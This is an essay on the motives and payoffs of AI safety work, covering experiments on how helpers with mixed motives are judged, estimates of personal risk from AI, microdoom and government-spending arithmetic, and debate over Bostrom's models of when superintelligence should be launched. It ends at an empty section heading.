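Hafenbrädl argues that observers compare a helper who gains with a kinder person because people reserve praise, trust and status for those who give something up to help others. Someone who helps for her own benefit and lets others admire her seems to be claiming a reward she hasn't earned, which looks like cheating. People don't judge someone who goes to the cinema this way, because she isn't claiming that reward.

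If this is right, helpers who don't seek admiration should escape the penalty. In one of his experiments, 601 people read about a resort owner who cares only about money. He scored 6.53 out of 9 for morality if he cleaned up a polluted beach for his guests and advertised the clean-up, and 6.98 if he kept quiet about it. That was about the same as the 7.15 he scored if he did no good deed and refurbished the kitchen and pool instead.

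Admitting the selfish motive should also help. Hafenbrädl rewrote the volunteering story so that the man tells the woman at his interview that he is only there because he wants to date her. His morality then scored 5.07 at the shelter and 5.09 at the coffee shop, so his good deed no longer counted against him. In another story, the owner of a small drug company asks investors for loans. She plans to give a new drug to poor people for free, and also expects it to earn her company $7 million. She scored 6.32 if she told the investors only about the poor, 7.99 if she also told them about the profit, and 7.45 if she had no plan to help anyone.

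Hafenbrädl also ran an experiment with real money, in which 1,522 people decided how much of 30 cents to entrust to a partner. Some partners had refused to give a bonus to charity and changed their minds only when he offered them a larger one. Participants sent such a partner 5.6 cents less on average if the partner merely announced the donation, and 2.6 cents less if the partner admitted what had prompted it. The admission reduced the loss of trust by about half, but participants still trusted these partners less than people whose donation record they didn't know.

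An AI safety worker who says openly that she is also working to protect her own life may therefore lose less credit than one who lets people think her work is purely a sacrifice for humanity. Her case is also milder than that of the man at the shelter, because self-interest was his only reason for being there.

### Mixed motives and the amount of good

Effective altruists would expect a helper who does five times as much good to get much more praise. Erlandsson, Wingren and Andersson tested this in *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* by varying how much people helped and how or why they did it. The larger amount was usually five times the smaller, a 400% increase that they call 500%. In their main study, 459 Americans read ten stories and rated each helper on a scale from −2 to +5.

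One story described a man who volunteered at a soup kitchen. On a scale where zero was neutral, participants rated him 3.53 on average if he wanted to contribute to his community and 1.99 if he was also hoping to spend time with a woman he liked. Volunteering for ten hours a week instead of two raised his average rating only from 2.53 to 3.01. Participants preferred the man who gave two hours for purely altruistic reasons to the man who gave ten with mixed motives, though they still had a good impression of the man with mixed motives.

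Fear may reduce the credit a helper gets in much the same way. Another story described a donor who gives every month, either out of empathy for people in need or to avoid her own distress. She scored 3.19 when her motive was empathy and 1.94 when it was avoiding distress, while giving $30 instead of $6 barely changed her score. If observers see the engineer's fear of AI as distress that she wants to relieve, they may give her less credit even though she chose an effective way to deal with it.

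Helpers who lived comfortably also got less credit. A doctor who volunteered in poor areas of Rio de Janeiro, shared the residents' hardships, and saved five lives a year made a better impression than a doctor who saved 40 but lived in luxury when off duty. Many AI safety researchers live comfortably, and observers may hold that against them however useful their research is.

In a later study with 398 Swedish students, Erlandsson and colleagues first asked half the participants how much good the helper was doing. The question slightly improved the ratings of most helpers, but it did not make participants more sensitive to the amount of help. *It pays to be nice, but not really nice* (Klein and Epley, 2014) describes a similar result. Participants' opinion of a man who found a bag of money fell as he kept more of it, but their opinion of a man who gave some of his award money to charity did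 not keep rising as he gave more.

These studies may exaggerate people's indifference to results. Each of Erlandsson's participants saw only one version of each story, so someone who read about a man volunteering ten hours a week couldn't compare him with a man volunteering two. Participants who read both of Newman and Cain's stories recognised that helping at the shelter did more good than serving coffee. That comparison would be harder for AI safety work because its benefits are so uncertain.

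### When the observer is in danger too

None of these experiments tested how people judge AI safety workers, and any loss of credit for them may depend on what the observer believes about AI. The leukaemia studies compare a donor affected by the disease with one who is not, but if AI could kill everyone, everyone has a stake. Observers who accept that danger have no colleague without a stake to compare a safety worker with, and they may be grateful to her for protecting them too. Gratitude makes no sense to observers who think the danger is imaginary, though they can still believe she acts out of fear for herself.

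Lin-Healy and Small asked participants whether they had personally known a leukaemia victim, and taking the answers into account did not change the results. But having known a victim is a poor substitute for a shared danger, because it does not put a person at risk of leukaemia. The analysis also did not show whether those participants judged the bereaved donor more gently than others did.

People may compare helpers with and without a stake when they consider different causes. A Californian who pays for malaria nets is like the donor who has known no victim, while her neighbour who funds AI safety is paying to reduce a danger to himself. Observers may give the malaria donor more credit just because he has a stake and she doesn't, even if both gifts do equal good and both donors care equally about strangers. This could help explain why the accusation of class interest sounds plausible to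 people who have not compared the two causes.

Observers may also give some AI safety workers less credit than others. The engineer's colleagues would die in the same catastrophe, but she has a young child and talks about her fear. If suspicion depends on how visible a person's connection to the cause is, she will lose more credit than a colleague who never talks about himself, though his stake in survival may be just as large.

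The experiments help explain why people make these judgements, but they don't show that the judgements are correct. Participants predicted that the bereaved donor was less likely to give away her old clothes, but she was fictional, so the prediction couldn't be tested. People who read about both volunteers no longer rated the one at the shelter as less moral, which suggests that the harsher rating came partly from reading about only one of them. Hafenbrädl, however, thinks it is useful to reserve praise for help that requires sacrifice, because this encourages people to help when they have no selfish reason to.

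He may be right about praise, but ratings can't settle the moral question of whether the engineer deserves less of it. Praise is also different from support. The people who turned down the for-profit promoter left their charity with less money, and a donor would make a similar mistake by refusing to fund a good AI safety group because its staff were afraid for their own lives.

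## How much does one person's AI safety work protect that person?

How much the engineer's work protects her depends on how large a danger AI poses to her and how much of that danger she can remove. She may face a serious danger and still be unable to do much about it.

### How likely AI is to kill one person

In 2022 a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, a 23-year-old man living in the UK, estimated his chances of dying within the next 30 years. He put the chance of death from AI at 3.7% and the chance of death from anything else at 5.3%. By these estimates, if he died in that time, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause.

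He used the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's estimates of how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was to arrive in each year. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He also used the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of a 7.9% risk of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived, and British actuarial tables for the ordinary death rate at each age. The 3.7% and the 7.9% together imply slightly less than an even chance that AGI would arrive by 2052.

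The writer himself had several doubts. Hardly anyone outside effective altruism had studied these questions seriously, so the figures came from people already inclined to worry. The 41% also looks large because few people die between 23 and 53. Over a whole lifetime, the chance of dying from AI could never exceed 7.9% on his assumptions, while the chance of dying from something else approaches 100%.

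He had also ignored other catastrophes. A commenter added nuclear war, assuming a 0.39% chance each year of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia and a 50% chance that it would kill any particular Briton. On those assumptions, nuclear war was slightly more likely to kill a Briton over 30 years than all the ordinary causes together, which would reduce AI's share from 41% to about a quarter. The writer accepted the point and added a warning to his post.

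Another commenter noticed that Carlsmith's figure, like the one from the AI Impacts survey, includes futures in which people lose power but survive. If only half of these catastrophes would kill everyone, the young man's risk from AI falls to about 1.9%, and its share of his total risk to 26%. A third commenter thought the AI figure could easily be ten times too high or too low, so the share might be anywhere from 6% to 87%. The writer replied that the ordinary death rates are uncertain too, since they assume that medicine, war and disease will stay as they are. The writer added that people have to compare rough numbers with better ones all the time.

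A later model, posted pseudonymously on LessWrong, gave more dramatic results. It gave an American born in 2001 a 35% chance of dying from AI and a 43% chance of surviving until AI helps to solve ageing. Most of the remaining 22% was the chance of dying before AGI arrived or of old age afterwards. The dates for AGI came from Metaculus, a forecasting site, with a median of 2034. The chance of surviving AGI was the author's own estimate, described as relatively pessimistic. With later dates and more conventional odds of survival, the risk of death from AI fell to 1–4% for most people. One commenter called the assumption about ageing "extremely wild", because researchers have to wait for people to age.

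AI has since developed quickly, and both models are now mostly of historical interest. In July 2026 Metaculus's forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, a little earlier than the LessWrong model assumed and about two decades earlier than the 2022 estimate implied. Hubinger put the danger itself at more than 10% within a decade. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* puts an average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade at about 1%. AI accounts for somewhat more than half of that. Even 1% is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. On any of these estimates, the engineer has good reason to want somebody to make AI safer.

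### How much of the danger one career removes

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the engineer's whole career achieves one microdoom, that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, and that changing jobs costs her $500,000 in lost income.

Economists put a price on safety with the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people will pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, the value is $10 million, about the figure that US government agencies use. At that value, one microdoom is worth $10 to the engineer, which is less than the extra pay she would get by staying at the software company.

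The LessWrong author estimated that a day's skiing carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, so skiing one day less would protect her as much as averting one microdoom. She also guessed that living healthily and avoiding dangerous activities could improve a person's chance of surviving until AGI by around one percentage point, which is 10,000 times as much protection.

Her career would have to reduce the risk by 5 percentage points ($500,000 ÷ $10 million), or 50,000 microdooms, for her own added safety to be worth the $500,000. The required reduction may be even larger, because the $10 million value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks, and few people have enough money to keep paying at the same rate for large ones.

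The answer is very different if the engineer also cares about strangers. One microdoom saves an average of 8,000 of the people now alive, although it will almost certainly save nobody and has a tiny chance of saving everyone. Let *w* be the weight she gives to each stranger's life compared with her own. The career is then worth $10 × (1 + 8,000,000,000*w*) to her. When *w* is about 0.000006, this equals the $500,000 she gives up. At that weight, she cares about 160,000 strangers together as much as she cares about herself, which is far from impartial. She gives up an average of $62.50 for each life saved, so the move is justified for anyone who would pay that much to save a stranger.

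If the engineer's new job pays as well as her old one, self-interest no longer counts against it. But the $10 gives her little selfish reason to take it either, because a slightly better salary or a more pleasant office would be worth far more to her. A selfish person who calculated this correctly might still work on AI safety, but for the pay, the status or the interesting problems. The engineer may have changed jobs out of fear, without calculating the benefit to herself.

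Someone who expects AI to cure ageing may value her survival at much more than $10 million. But averting one microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of AI catastrophe, would be worth $500,000 to her only if she valued her life at $500 billion. Strangers would also live longer, so her share of the total benefit would be just as small.

Rich donors have more reason to pay for their own protection because they can afford to spend more on it. A donor who would give $1 million to escape a 1-in-1,000 risk of death in effect values her life at $1 billion. A $1 million gift to AI safety would be worthwhile for her own sake if it achieved 1,000 microdooms. If she valued her life at the usual $10 million, the gift would have to achieve 100,000 microdooms.

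Nobody knows how many microdooms a career averts. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimated the figure in two ways. The first assumed that expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, with each person contributing equally, which gives about 10 microdooms a career. The second assumed that a tenth of the people do 90% of the good, which gives a typical worker between 10 and 270 microdooms, with a median of 31 and a mean of 286. The post concluded that one more worker averts at least one microdoom, but this follows only if the field as a whole reduces the risk about as much as the post assumed.

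Averages for the field can also mislead someone who is deciding whether to join it. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* pointed out that cutting the number of researchers from 1,000 to 500 would probably reduce the chance of preventing a disaster by much less than half. The last person to join therefore achieves less than the average, and even less if someone almost as good would otherwise have taken the job.

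*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, an EA Forum post, estimates that an additional early-career researcher's work is equivalent to giving a few million dollars a year to charities of the kind GiveWell recommends. The writer tried to allow for the possibility that someone else would have filled the role, and chose assumptions that a sceptic might accept. The writer endorsed the result only as a demonstration of what those assumptions imply.

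The table shows how the result changes with the guess, keeping the other assumptions the same. The last column gives the smallest weight she would have to place on each stranger's life, compared with her own, to justify losing $500,000.

| Microdooms in a career | Worth to the engineer | Present lives saved on average | Weight needed on each stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −$10 | −8,000 | No weight is enough |
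| 0 | $0 | 0 | No weight is enough |
| 0.01 | $0.10 | 80 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1 | $10 | 8,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 31 | $310 | 248,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 286 | $2,860 | 2.3 million | 1 in 46 million |
| 50,000 | $500,000 | 400 million | None |

An altruist also has to consider other uses of the $500,000. To save as many people as a malaria charity could with that money, her safety career would have to achieve at least one-eightieth of a microdoom.

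The figure can be negative, because safety work can also help a careless company build a more powerful system sooner. The engineer's figure should average over the good and bad outcomes. If she has a 60% chance of averting three microdooms and a 40% chance of adding two, her career averts one on average. If the true average is minus one, she personally loses only $10 worth of safety, but 8,000 other people die on average.

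### Free riders and voters

The engineer bears the whole burden of her career change but receives one eight-billionth of the protection. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why this discourages people from contributing. Each member of a large group may want a public good, but one member's contribution barely changes how much of it there is. A member who cares only about herself will therefore leave the work to others, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody does it. Economists call a person who benefits without contributing a free rider.

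Olson thought groups could escape this problem in a few ways. One member may gain enough from the good to provide it alone. The head of an AI company might do this if she could cut the risk by several percentage points with one decision. A government can force everyone to contribute through taxes. Or the group can offer contributors something that free riders don't get, as when a trade union provides insurance only to its members. In AI safety, these rewards include good pay, status and absorbing problems. On Olson's account, a field that had to rely on self-interested people could not recruit them without such rewards, though critics point to the rewards as signs of selfishness.

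Shulman and Thornley make the same point about global catastrophes, writing that "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest" even though many people would benefit from one. They hope people willing to make sacrifices for others will persuade governments to act.

Elections pose a similar puzzle. One vote almost never decides a national election, so a purely self-interested person has little reason to vote. Some theorists answer that people enjoy voting or want to look like responsible citizens. In *Voting as a Rational Choice*, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) argue instead that people vote for the good of others, and that this can make voting rational even in a very large country.

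In Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008), Gelman explains that the chance of one vote deciding an election is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. A voter's own benefit from a better government stays the same as *n* grows, so her expected personal gain shrinks towards zero. But the total benefit to the country grows in proportion to *n*, which cancels the 1/*n*, so the expected total benefit of her vote approaches a constant.

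Suppose a better government would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, and one vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding who governs. The vote is worth a thousandth of a cent to the voter and $3,000 to the whole country. If she gives each stranger a hundredth of the weight she gives herself, she values the vote at about $30, enough to justify a short walk to the polling station. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) says that "there is no puzzle" about voting for people with altruistic motives.

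The engineer is in much the same position as this voter. She is very unlikely to make the decisive contribution, but the number of people who would benefit makes up for the small chance. When turnout falls, each remaining vote is more likely to be decisive, which gives altruistic people more reason to vote and keeps turnout from collapsing. Likewise, when few people work on AI safety, an additional worker can expect to achieve more, so the engineer's altruistic reason to work on it was probably stronger when the field was small.

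But people can estimate the chance of a decisive vote from past elections, while there are no past AI catastrophes to use in estimating a microdoom. Voting also takes about an hour, while the engineer is giving up years. Gelman notes that the social benefit can influence voters even if they judge it inaccurately. This helps the theory explain why people vote, but someone who joins AI safety for the good of others may still have misjudged how much good she can do.

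In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people should not ignore a tiny chance when the stakes are high enough or when they face the chance many times. For example, a nuclear engineer can't dismiss a one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail disastrously if the reactor has many such components. This argument matters to an altruist, who has eight billion lives at stake, but it doesn't strengthen the case for someone who cares only about herself, because the calculation already counts her one-in-a-million chance at its full value of $10.

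Parfit also showed that self-interest can be collectively self-defeating. If everyone does what is best for herself, the result can be worse for everyone than if they had all acted differently. He did not think this meant that anyone had reasoned badly about her own interests, since each person who refuses to contribute saves more than she loses. But they would all be better off if something made them all contribute, so a selfish person can have good reason to vote for a tax that she would never pay voluntarily.

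### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley calculate what such a tax might buy. They recommend that the US government spend less than $400 billion over a decade on preventing pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring water for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They think it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

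If every American has the same chance of dying in such a catastrophe, this would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value of a statistical life that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit may not come until the end of the decade, Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

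If 330 million Americans split the programme's cost equally, each pays about $1,200 and gets about $1,960 worth of safety, so even someone who cares only about herself gains. But if she alone pays $1,200 and it reduces the risk in proportion, she gets less than a thousandth of a cent's worth of safety for herself.

The weakest part of the calculation is the 0.1 percentage points, which is based on informed judgement rather than measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true figure is below about 0.06 points, the programme's costs exceed its benefits on these assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost even with the low value of life and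 the high discount rate.

The result is also weak evidence about AI in particular, because only about $10 billion of the money would go to AI safety and governance. Most would go to preventing pandemics, and that part of the programme would be worthwhile even if it only made pandemics like COVID-19 less likely.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers the risk from AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He imagines a typical person who divides her income between ordinary consumption and reducing that risk. After about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. Spending more on safety leaves her less to consume now but makes her more likely to survive. She should keep spending on safety until another dollar would be worth as much to her if she spent it on consumption instead.

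From this, Jones derives a simple formula:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Here *s* is the share of income a person should spend on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones cautiously sets effectiveness at 0.01 and the risk at 1%. An average American's remaining life, valued at $10 million, is worth about 180 times what she consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on safety.

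His full model gives larger numbers. In the main version, he assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if the risk is 1% but spending can remove only a fifth of it.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

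Jones calls his main calculation selfish because it gives no weight to future generations. But it assumes that when a typical person chooses how much to spend on safety, everyone else spends the same amount, and the risk depends on the total. According to Jones, spending something is worthwhile if the product of its effectiveness and the value of the lives at risk is greater than 1, and with his main assumptions it is about 3. For one American who values her life just as highly but whose decision affects nobody else's spending, the product is about 3 divided by 330 million. This is far below 1, so she should spend nothing.

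### Do societies behave this way?

Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, questioned the surveys of AI researchers that Jones cites as evidence of the danger, because the wording of a question can change people's answers. This matters less than it might, because Jones assumed a 1% risk, and the median answers were 5% or 10%. Lashkari also asked whether a society can buy safety separately from AI itself, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI. If a measure slows down useful AI, people lose benefits while they wait, and Jones's model leaves out this loss.

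Jones supports his large numbers by comparing AI with COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) objects that a person who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected herself, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. No person or government can reserve protection from an AI catastrophe like this. Chevalier also doubts an assumption shared by Jones's model and the microdoom example, that people value preventing extinction at the sum of what they would pay to prevent each individual death.

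She looks at asteroid defence to see what governments pay to prevent this kind of disaster. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion and reduced the chance that an asteroid wipes out its population over ten years by 12 in a million. With 340 million Americans at risk, that is about $750,000 for each life saved on average, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method implies. The American public does not seem to oppose the spending. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

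This is evidence of what governments do, and they may well spend less than their citizens' interests justify. Chevalier's calculation already ignores everyone outside the United States, so benefits to foreigners can't by themselves explain the low figure. One explanation, following Olson's argument, is that even a voter who wants protection from asteroids gains almost nothing personally by campaigning for it. Voters may also find very small probabilities hard to judge, as Chevalier suggests, and would have even more trouble with AI, where experts disagree about the probability.

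Countries can be free riders as well. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so about 4% of the lives saved by a safer world would be American. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, that is enough to make their programme worthwhile for the United States even if no other country contributes. A country of five million people would gain only about $10 billion worth of safety if its citizens valued their lives as highly as Americans do, so it would do better to let the United States pay. Even for the United States, some measures would be worthwhile only if several countries shared the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion project that would cut the risk by 0.1 points.

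Chevalier worries that some countries might do worse than free ride. If the United States restricted its AI companies, a poorer country might have more to gain from developing AI quickly, and could offset some of the added safety by doing so. Jones told Gilson that AI companies already face this kind of dilemma. Each can reason that the danger will be about the same whether or not it slows down, and that it is safer staying in the race.

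## When do self-interest and altruism call for different choices?

A selfish person and an altruist both want to avoid an AI catastrophe, even if the selfish one would rather leave the work to somebody else. They may still disagree about when companies should build advanced AI, because it might help cure ageing. Someone who would die during a delay loses the chance of a cure, even if the delay makes everyone else safer.

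### Getting there in time

In *Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong admitted to wanting AGI to arrive "in the last possible moment", after as much safety research as possible but before the writer and the people close to them die. The writer had never met anyone else who said this, and the few people who heard it in person seemed suspicious or hostile.

The writer thought the wish was fairly ordinary. Most people care much more about themselves and their families than about strangers, and even less about people who may live centuries from now. The few who give those future people a lot of weight have to reject the wish. The writer suspected that some people have it secretly or without realising it, and that this might explain part of the disagreement over whether to slow AI down.

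The free-rider problem sets each person against everyone else. The writer thought that wishes about when life-extending AI should arrive would instead set age groups against each other, because people of the same age want roughly the same date. If a society openly agreed on a date, it would be deciding who might live indefinitely and who would die before the AI arrived, and it could hardly compensate those who died. One commenter said that the worst day for such an AI to arrive would be a week after the commenter's own death, and the best day a week before it.

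Another commenter did not want the date to depend on anyone's personal life expectancy, and thought most decent people would give up their lives to save their civilisation. Someone else agreed with the post completely and cared little about a glorious future without the people they loved. A third reader also agreed but supported a pause, because they expected AGI to kill everyone, were still fairly young, and wanted a few more years. So the same selfish motive can lead one person to want AI sooner and another later.

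Some replies argued that speeding up AI is a poor survival strategy even for a selfish person. The LessWrong writer who modeled deaths from AI pointed out that people in their twenties or thirties have only about a 10% chance of dying before AGI arrives. On this view, acceleration makes sense only for someone who values their own life above everything else combined and would probably die before AGI without it, and most other people would gain more from safety work.

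Rough arithmetic supports this for the engineer. If her chance of dying from ordinary causes is 0.1% a year, getting AGI a year sooner improves her chance of living to see it by about 0.1 percentage points. Averting one microdoom therefore protects her about as much as getting AGI nine hours sooner. For an 80-year-old whose chance of dying is 5% a year, the equivalent is about ten minutes. One person can't do much to speed up AI either, and trying to may add to the danger, but the argument is clearly weaker for old people.

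The commenters also disagreed about medicine. A doctor was about 70% confident that within 20 years, even without AGI, treatments would begin to extend people's lives faster than they aged. Someone who believes this can wait for safer AI. The reader who completely agreed with the post thought the chance of such progress without AI was negligible. Two equally selfish people of the same age could therefore want AGI at different times because they disagree about how quickly medicine will advance without it.

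### Risky surgery

Bostrom's earlier work on future generations helped persuade people that preventing extinction should come before almost anything else. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets future generations aside and asks when people alive now should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He takes a person-affecting view, in which outcomes matter only to the extent that they are better or worse for particular people, here those already alive.

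Bostrom's calculation gives equal weight to each of about eight billion people, whereas an egoist would count only herself. A healthy 25-year-old who accepted the calculation might have to support a date that was worse for her because it was better for sick and elderly strangers.

Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, and that the only alternative is never to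 launch it. Launching raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The general condition also allows for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400 in the example, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are how good a year of life is before and after. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise only from 97% to 98.6%. But if AI added just 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good. Being willing to accept a very high risk therefore depends mostly on assuming that AI will cure ageing.

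Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance:

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

In this formula, *t* is the delay in years, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the risk of launching today, and *r* is the continuous rate at which research shrinks that risk. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table shows the best delay for several starting risks and rates of progress, where 5% progress means a 20% risk falls to 19% after a year.

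| Risk of launching today | 1% progress a year | 5% progress | 10% progress | 50% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Delays are longest when the risk is high and progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, the research is soon done, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement.

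Bostrom then adds that people should wait longer if they care less about years in the distant future, because a very long life is then worth less to them. They should also wait longer if each extra year is worth less to them the more years they have. Few people, for example, would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. If life would be better after the launch, they should usually go sooner.

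In Bostrom's most detailed models, the speed of safety progress depends on whether the AI exists yet. Once developers have a system they could launch, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects them to make it safer very quickly for weeks or months, then fairly quickly for about a year, before progress slows. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because a short pause once the system exists would achieve more than the same pause earlier.

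His pauses usually last months or a few years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban that could last decades, even though people would have to go without some of AI's benefits in the meantime. A ban that long would leave most people who are already old with no chance of a longer life through AI.

Bostrom doesn't think his models are enough to settle policy, because during a real pause developers might move to countries with fewer controls, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He also notes that the people who control the launch date may always be healthy and not very old, which would give them reason to delay. By the time they were old, a younger group with the same reason might have replaced them.

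### Objections to the surgery comparison

A LessWrong commenter thought a footnote undermined Bostrom's case. In it, Bostrom allows the risk of doom to mean the average share of humanity that dies, so his simplest model gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. The commenter imagined a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so on that model people should accept the deal.

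The commenter expected almost everyone to find this deal horrible. But it leaves about 240 million people who could have children and rebuild, while Bostrom's gamble would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about the future should therefore think the gamble is worse. The commenter concluded that only a purely selfish person, or someone willing to accept the deal, could support the gamble.

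Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He built the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He added that killing people chosen at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the average result is the same. Some people also object to such unequal outcomes, however fairly the victims are chosen.

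These replies are reasonable, but they make it harder to rely on average life expectancy. If it matters how people die and whether they had a fair chance, it may also matter whether they agreed to the risk. A patient chooses surgery for herself, while a company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for everyone.

In *Full speed ahead!*, lack of consent is one of the mathematician Olle Häggström's main objections to an early AI launch. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority should agree first. He also doubts that most people share the preferences in Bostrom's models. He expects they would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He opposes an early launch even though, at his age, he has more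 to gain from one than a young person does.

Häggström is particularly angry that Bostrom leaves out future people after doing so much to draw attention to them. Bostrom says in the paper that he is examining only one perspective, but Häggström calls this statement "a kind of deniability clause". In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He also pointed out that governments usually care about even fewer people, since they give little weight to foreigners.

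The paper's claim that superintelligence is like surgery rather than Russian roulette sounds like a conclusion about the whole moral question, though the paper studies only one part of it. Studying one part is legitimate, but the claim is more convincing when limited to people alive today.

The commenter who proposed the deal tested the model and found that counting future people can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. The best launch date for people now alive is about nine years away, when the risk is still 32%. Waiting 22 years would reduce their life expectancy by about a tenth but lower the risk to 16%. They would not have to care very much about future generations to think the longer wait worthwhile.

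### Acceleration for other people's sake

Someone can favour faster AI without being selfish. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) bases its case for speed on medicine and prosperity for the billions of people alive today. A young, healthy person could accept this argument while expecting older strangers to gain the most.

Barnett doubts that anyone can predict how a policy will affect the world over billions of years. He also rejects the comparison between AI and an asteroid that wipes out all complex life, because an AI that killed humanity might build its own civilisation and spread through space. He therefore thinks the main harm would be the deaths of the eight billion people alive at the time. That second argument will not persuade someone who thinks an AI civilisation might contain little of value, or who cares whether humanity in particular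 continues.

If Barnett is right to focus on people alive today, the choice depends on how much each year of delay reduces the risk of extinction. He would accept a one-year delay to reduce that risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to reduce it by one. A ten-point reduction would save 800 million present lives on average, far more than the 62 million or so people who die in a year. A one-point reduction would save 80 million, far fewer than the 620 million or so who die in a decade at the present rate. Barnett estimates that nearly a billion people would die without AI's medical advances during the ten-year delay.

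His support for acceleration therefore depends on his belief that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, anaesthesia and lifts became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. That process requires people to survive a failure and learn from it, as engineers did with plane crashes. It would not work for an AI failure that killed everyone, though smaller failures might provide some warning.

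People who discussed Bostrom's paper also disagreed about whether a pause would harm the sick or only fail to help them. One supporter of acceleration compared a government that blocks AI research to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. A critic thought the disease would be to blame, and compared the government to a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. A ban is more forceful than retirement, but neither comparison includes the risk that the surgeon's operation would kill everyone in the city.

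### Waiting at 25 and at 80

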